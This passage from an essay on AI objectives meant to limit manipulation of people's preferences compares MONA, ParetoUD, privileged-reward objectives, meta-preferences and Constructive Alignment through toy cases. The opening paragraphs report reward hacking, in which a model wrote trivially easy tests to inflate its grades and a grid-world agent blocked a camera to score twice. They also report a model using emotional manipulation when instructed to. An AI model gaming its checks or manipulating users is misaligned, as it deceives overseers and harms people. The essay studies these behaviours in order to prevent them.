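Some language-model experiments are relevant to these methods, although they test reward hacking and instructions to manipulate, not changes in real people's preferences. Farquhar and colleagues, who developed MONA, describe the recommender with a frozen preference model as a special case of their method. In one of their experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a program and then wrote code that was graded on those tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, much as a recommender might cultivate users who are easy to please. Its code then did badly on independent tests. A model trained with MONA on the same feedback got lower grades on its own tests but did better on the independent ones.

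Such methods need a good source of approval. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used a small grid-world where an agent can block a camera and score twice. With perfect approval, the agent did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. With approval that a model had learned from examples, the best agent never cheated, but it did the task only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this low completion rate to too little training. The runs lasted at most about 3,000 steps, against about a million in the original, so they show little about whether learned approval would prevent a competent agent from cheating.

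*CogManip* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 turned to strategies of emotional control when researchers instructed it to push users towards a particular option or to make them more dependent. This is some evidence that removing such goals would help, at least when they come from a prompt. Applying a path-specific objective to a chatbot would be harder, because a chatbot achieves almost everything by changing what someone thinks. The designer would have to separate the changes in belief that make an answer useful from the changes in preference that the score should ignore.

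### No credit for good influence

All these methods make it hard for an agent to be rewarded for helping someone's preferences improve. Path-specific and natural-shifts scoring consider only whether the improvement would have happened anyway. A penalty on induced shifts applies to improvements as well as harmful changes. Where its assumption holds, decoupled approval cancels an action's effect on later ratings, even if those ratings rise because the person has learned to appreciate what they are rating.

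Diana is tired and doomscrolling on her couch. Her personal trainer's nudges would energise her, and she would then be glad of them. With inaction as the default, a path-specific trainer plans as if she will stay tired whatever it does. Tired Diana rates a nudge at −100, so the trainer leaves her on the couch, for the same reason that it would leave Bob alone.

Making daily nudges the default doesn't solve this. The trainer then assumes that Diana will be energised from tomorrow whatever it does today, so it still has no reason to give the first nudge. The next day she is still tired, and the trainer makes the same assumption about the day after.

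## Can an agent be allowed only the influence a person would accept?

People hire teachers, therapists and personal trainers partly to be changed by them. A trainer that lets Diana stay on the couch whenever she is tired is not doing its job, so an objective for such work has to allow some influence and rule out the rest.

The simplest rule for excluding bad influence excludes all of it. Carroll and colleagues call this the constrained real-time reward objective. The agent still maximises the real-time total, $U_{\text{RT}}$, but it may choose only policies under which the principal's preferences evolve exactly as they would under inaction:

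$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[U_{\text{RT}}(\xi)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta\mid\pi)=\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

An assistant under this rule could book Alice's train tickets if doing so didn't affect what she wants. But in all five examples for which Carroll and colleagues list the best policies, the rule permits only inaction (counting serving ordinary news as inaction in the clickbait example). They built the examples to study influence, so the rule would be less restrictive across a list of everyday tasks. Still, it forbids a lesson that raises the chance of a pupil coming to like algebra from 10% to 11%.

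Another gap in the rule is that it fixes how likely each course of preferences is, but not the circumstances in which each occurs. Suppose Bob has an even chance of becoming a conspiracy theorist on his own and, independently, an even chance of losing his job, which would leave him all day to watch videos. A system could convert him if he loses his job and keep him as he is if he doesn't. The overall chance of conversion is still one half, so the system satisfies the rule even though it determines Bob's outlook in both cases.

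### Letting every possible self compare

Carroll and colleagues propose another rule, which permits influence if every possible self is at least as well off with it as without the agent. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected total of a policy when preference state θ scores every step. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every reachable }\theta$$

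In other words, the person would not prefer inaction under any preferences the agent could bring about. Several policies may pass this test, so the agent must choose one that is Pareto efficient among them, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self and at least as good for all the others. The combined objective is called ParetoUD.

It applies the agreement rule from the advertising debate to whole policies. Carroll and colleagues also relate it to a dispute about nudges, which are small interventions meant to steer people's choices. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein suggested in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Pettigrew objected that the nudge might have manipulated that later judgement, and proposed that people should approve of the nudge both before and after it.

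ParetoUD permits nothing in Bob's case, because each conspiracy video lowers natural Bob's total by 110 points compared with inaction. Suppose instead that a single lesson turns a novice into a graduate. The novice rates the lesson at 1, the graduate rates it at 5, and both rate no lesson at 0. Both prefer the lesson, so ParetoUD selects it, although the strict rule would forbid it because it changes the pupil. ParetoUD never adds the 1 to the 5, so the two ratings don't have to be on the same scale.

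ParetoUD can allow influence even when the selves disagree about what is best. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they entered, but every version of Taylor thinks staying undecided is worst. ParetoUD lets the agent talk Taylor into either career and gives no reason to choose one over the other. If cookery schools paid the agent's owner a commission, the agent could always recommend cooking without breaking the rule.

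### How one self can veto everything

The novice's lesson passes only if no other self's rating counts. Suppose the tutor could also humiliate the pupil, who would then hate the subject and rate any lesson at −1. The tutor has no plan to do this, but the possibility makes the humiliated pupil a reachable self, who vetoes the kind lesson. A rating of −0.01 would also have blocked it, however highly the graduate rated the lesson.

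An agent that is better at persuasion could give a person a wider range of preferences, including those of a fanatic who would object to almost anything useful. Each possible set of preferences adds a condition that every policy must meet, so an agent that gains a new ability may, oddly, no longer be allowed to do something harmless, even if it never uses that ability. A designer could exclude preferences that only abuse would produce, but would then have to decide what counts as abuse.

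The veto can also be too weak, because each self judges the agent's policy as a whole. Suppose Bob's system can also filter his spam, which both Bobs value at 50 points per step on top of their other ratings. Their totals over three steps are as follows.

| Policy | Natural Bob | Influenced Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 30 | −300 |
| Filter spam, show no videos | 180 | −150 |
| Filter spam, show one video | 70 | 50 |
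| Filter spam, show two videos | −40 | 250 |

Showing two videos would leave natural Bob worse off than inaction, but showing one would not. Filtering with one video and filtering with none are both Pareto efficient, since the two versions of Bob prefer different options, so ParetoUD allows the system to convert him. The rule guarantees that Bob is no worse off than he would be without the system, but it may leave him worse off than a system that filtered his spam without changing his opinions.

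ParetoUD chooses inaction in four of the five examples. In the fifth, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for, so he drinks one. The agent can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three units and drinks two. Before being frightened, he rates drinking one unit at −1 and drinking two at 0, so he prefers the result. Once frightened, he rates drinking two at −5, because he is anxious and still missing his target, but he would rate drinking one even lower. If he were frightened enough to aim for four units, he would also prefer drinking two to drinking one.

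The only influence that ParetoUD selects in these examples works by scaring someone. His anxiety never counts against the policy because it belongs to the new preference state. His original self doesn't feel it, and his frightened self feels it whichever policy he is judging. Carroll and colleagues mark the result as hard to assess.

*Constructive Alignment* objects that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice, and that it makes alignment trivial unless we add some way to evaluate changes in preference. The first objection seems right for any agent that can change people a great deal. But inaction doesn't always satisfy ParetoUD, even though it always counts as unambiguously desirable. In Taylor's case it fails the efficiency test, because every self prefers both careers to inaction. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very conservative, and suggest that if there is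 nothing a system can do that all its possible users would accept, its designers might reconsider building it.

### What the person would want if they knew better

Instead of giving every self a veto, a designer could pick the one whose judgement deserves the most trust. Carroll and colleagues call this the privileged-reward objective:

$$\max_\pi\;EU_{\theta^*}(\pi)$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the chosen preference state. It doesn't have to be one the person could reach, so it can be the preferences of an idealised version of them who has all the facts and has thought carefully.

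*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes the best-known ideal of this kind. In its example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A does what he said without helping him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would want if he knew this, and proposes that a very powerful AI should serve what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were".

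The further this reasoning goes, the less we can trust it. Yudkowsky measures the distance between a person and their volition by how hard it would be to explain the volition to them. Fred would agree about box B at once. He might need years of education to accept other conclusions, and he might never understand some of them. Yudkowsky thinks that people helping a friend should stop at what the friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at predicting what a friend would eventually accept and too eager to run other people's lives. A powerful AI is different, because granting a foolish wish could kill the person who made it, even if the AI had warned them.

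Yudkowsky's proposal also makes it easier for our far wiser selves to stop something than to start it. An 80% chance that they would love cheesecake, for reasons we can't follow, is a good reason not to destroy all cheesecake but a poor reason to fill our lives with it. Applied to one person, this would let a well-informed Bob veto the conspiracy videos, but would give him much less power to have the system turn today's Bob into a Sanskrit scholar. That protects Bob from an overconfident guess about his ideals, but he would miss some improvements he would have been glad of.

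Even if the designer privileges the right preferences, an agent that serves them can move the person away from them. Suppose the man who drinks too little water would still want two units a day after learning everything about hydration. The agent serves this wish best by frightening him into wanting three, since he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. Likewise, if a fully informed Derek would still want to be a poet, an agent serving that wish turns him into someone who hates poetry. In both cases the objective uses the privileged preferences to score what the person does, and ignores whether he still holds them.

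### Preferences about being changed

One fix is to let people rate changes in their own preferences. Philosophers and economists call a wish about one's own wishes a second-order preference or meta-preference. A smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes has one. Carroll and colleagues suggest that reward functions could include such wishes if they also scored changes in preference.

This could distinguish Diana's case from Bob's, which has identical payoffs in the original model. Suppose that tired Diana hates being nudged but wishes she were the kind of person who exercised, and assigns 150 points to becoming energised. Over one step, a nudge is then worth −100 + 150 = 50 to her, compared with 10 for inaction. Energised Diana already values the nudge at 100 and inaction at −100, so ParetoUD now selects the nudge. If natural Bob assigns −150 points to becoming a conspiracy theorist, he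 rates the first video at −250 and vetoes it as before.

An agent can change second-order preferences too. According to Carroll and colleagues, the economist David George argued in 2001 that we can still judge a person's welfare as long as their second-order preferences don't change along with their first-order ones, and that most changes affect only first-order preferences. This fits the smoker, who still wishes he were free of the craving. It fits Bob less well, because people who adopt a conspiracy theory may be proud of having seen through the official story. Second-order preferences therefore give the least protection when an influence also changes how someone wants to be.

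### How the change came about

The rules so far judge influence mainly by its outcome. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that values really change, that some changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. Ammann judges legitimacy by the process of change, especially how much the person directs it and can slow, stop or redirect it.

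Suppose Alice comes to love cooking. If she asked her assistant for encouragement, knew what it was doing and could have told it to stop at any time, the change is probably legitimate. If the assistant secretly cancelled her restaurant bookings until she gave in, it isn't, even if she loves cooking just as much. We can draw this distinction without deciding whether loving cooking is good for her. The first case is also an argument against the strict rule that preferences must evolve as they would if the assistant did nothing, because that rule would stop Alice from getting help with a change she had chosen.

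Being able to stop an influence protects a person only while they still have some reason to stop it. Influenced Bob can switch off his feed whenever he likes, but the videos have removed his wish to. A fast change is therefore more worrying than a slow one that gives the person time for second thoughts. Requiring that people be able to stop can also be too strict, since it would rule out a clinic that doesn't let patients leave during the first week, and someone may have good reasons for entering one.

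A designer could also restrict how the agent persuades people. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts rhetoric, which tries to convince an audience for some purpose, with the philosophical inquiry that began with Socrates. It calls such inquiry the only general model so far for systematically changing people's views while preserving their autonomy. An assistant that followed this model would ask Bob what would count against his theory instead of trying to convince him. That seems a better way to treat him, although whoever chooses the questions still has some control over what he concludes.

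Researchers already have to draw this line when they examine real conversations. Under the rubric in *Who's in Charge?*, an AI has not distorted someone's values if it helps them put into words values they already held, or if it corrects a factual mistake and their values shift naturally as a result. Regret about an action counts as a sign of distortion only if the person acted on values they had taken from the AI. But assessors must also tell "genuine learning" from "inappropriate adoption", which is the distinction we wanted the rubric to explain. A thoroughly converted user may also show no regret.

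### Several limits instead of one verdict

Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran's *Constructive Alignment* combines several of these ideas. The agent tries to improve a person's estimated well-being over the whole course of events, but may use only policies that respect certain limits. Kanwal and Tran call these limits meta-preferences, although the designer states them as constraints instead of deriving them from the person's own second-order wishes. They divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants through goals and identity to lasting values, and track beliefs separately.

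| Constraint | What it limits | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between the layers, added up over time | How much conflict to allow |
| Reflective endorsement | How much the person, looking back at the end, would rather things had gone differently | How much regret to allow |
| Bounded influence | How far preferences move from a baseline | The baseline, the measure of distance and two limits |
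| Epistemic integrity | Growth in factual errors that shape preferences | What counts as an error |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Loss of future options when the agent is unsure what the person wants | How much weight to give to keeping options open |

The first two constraints do little to protect Bob. Once the system has converted him, his wants, goals and identity may be consistent with one another, perhaps more than they were before. Reflective endorsement depends on the judgment of the converted Bob, who is delighted with the change. The final-reward objective has the same weakness because it also relies on his later judgment.

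Tracking beliefs separately means that an epistemic integrity constraint can distinguish two cases that looked the same in the DR-MDP. If the videos convert Bob by giving him false beliefs, they break the constraint, whereas a nudge to exercise need not mislead Diana about anything. The constraint doesn't help if Bob learns to enjoy the videos without believing them, and Kanwal and Tran say that it covers only factual error, not moral disagreement.

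Bounded influence is meant to deal with changes of taste as well. It sets two limits on the distance $d$ between the preferences expected at time $t$ under the agent's policy $\pi$ and under a baseline $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta(t)=d\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)\le\delta_{\max}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_t\Delta(t)\le B$$

Kanwal and Tran describe the first as a limit on how fast preferences may shift, but as written it caps the distance from the baseline at every moment, so it also stops a slow drift that goes too far. The second limits the sum of these distances over time, so lasting changes use more of the budget. If a tutor gives a pupil a permanent love of mathematics that moves the pupil's preferences one unit from where they would otherwise have been, that unit counts at every step, and a budget of 100 runs out after 100 steps. A fad of the same size that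 fades after a week would use far less.

The formula also compares averages, so opposite changes can cancel out. A system that was equally likely to turn a moderate into a committed left-winger or a committed right-winger would leave the average unchanged and use none of its budget. Comparing whole distributions, as Carroll and colleagues do, would detect this.

The rule can permit the tutor's influence if the baseline changes. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education, the baseline could be a human tutor instead of minimal intervention. If a good human tutor would have given the pupil the same love of mathematics, the distance is zero. The rule then permits whatever the chosen human would have done, including that person's mistakes.

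### When leaving people alone is the harm

Kanwal and Tran say that a no-intervention baseline is suitable for limiting manipulation but fails where a person's preferences already encode structural harm, as in cases of discrimination, addiction and violence. If a man's craving for a drug would grow without intervention, a rule that keeps his preferences close to that course would limit treatment as well as exploitation. They argue that an agent may have to intervene in such cases to preserve the person's agency.

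That seems right for an addict who wants to recover. It is riskier as a general permission, because people who want to change others often describe their current values as damaged. An employer could say that staff who value their evenings have a harmful attitude to work, and relax the limits on the assistant that talks to them. Kanwal and Tran point to medical ethics, which distinguishes autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or illness. An independent doctor could make that judgement about the addict, but it is harder to say who should make it about a voter or an employee.

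Kanwal and Tran do not specify the limits, and describe choosing them as partly a moral decision. They think systems with more influence should face stricter requirements. The company that runs a system could set its limits, but Carroll and colleagues warn that commercial incentives often conflict with users' well-being. A regulator or professional body would have less to gain from manipulating users, but it would have to set the same limits for people who want very different amounts of change.

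The person could set the limits instead, which best fits the idea of influence they would accept. When Diana installs her trainer, it might ask how hard it may push her. If she answers while energised, she will let it push hard, and if she answers while tired, she may forbid it to push at all. The designer could wait until she had answered in both states and use the stricter limit, but then tired Diana would have her veto back.
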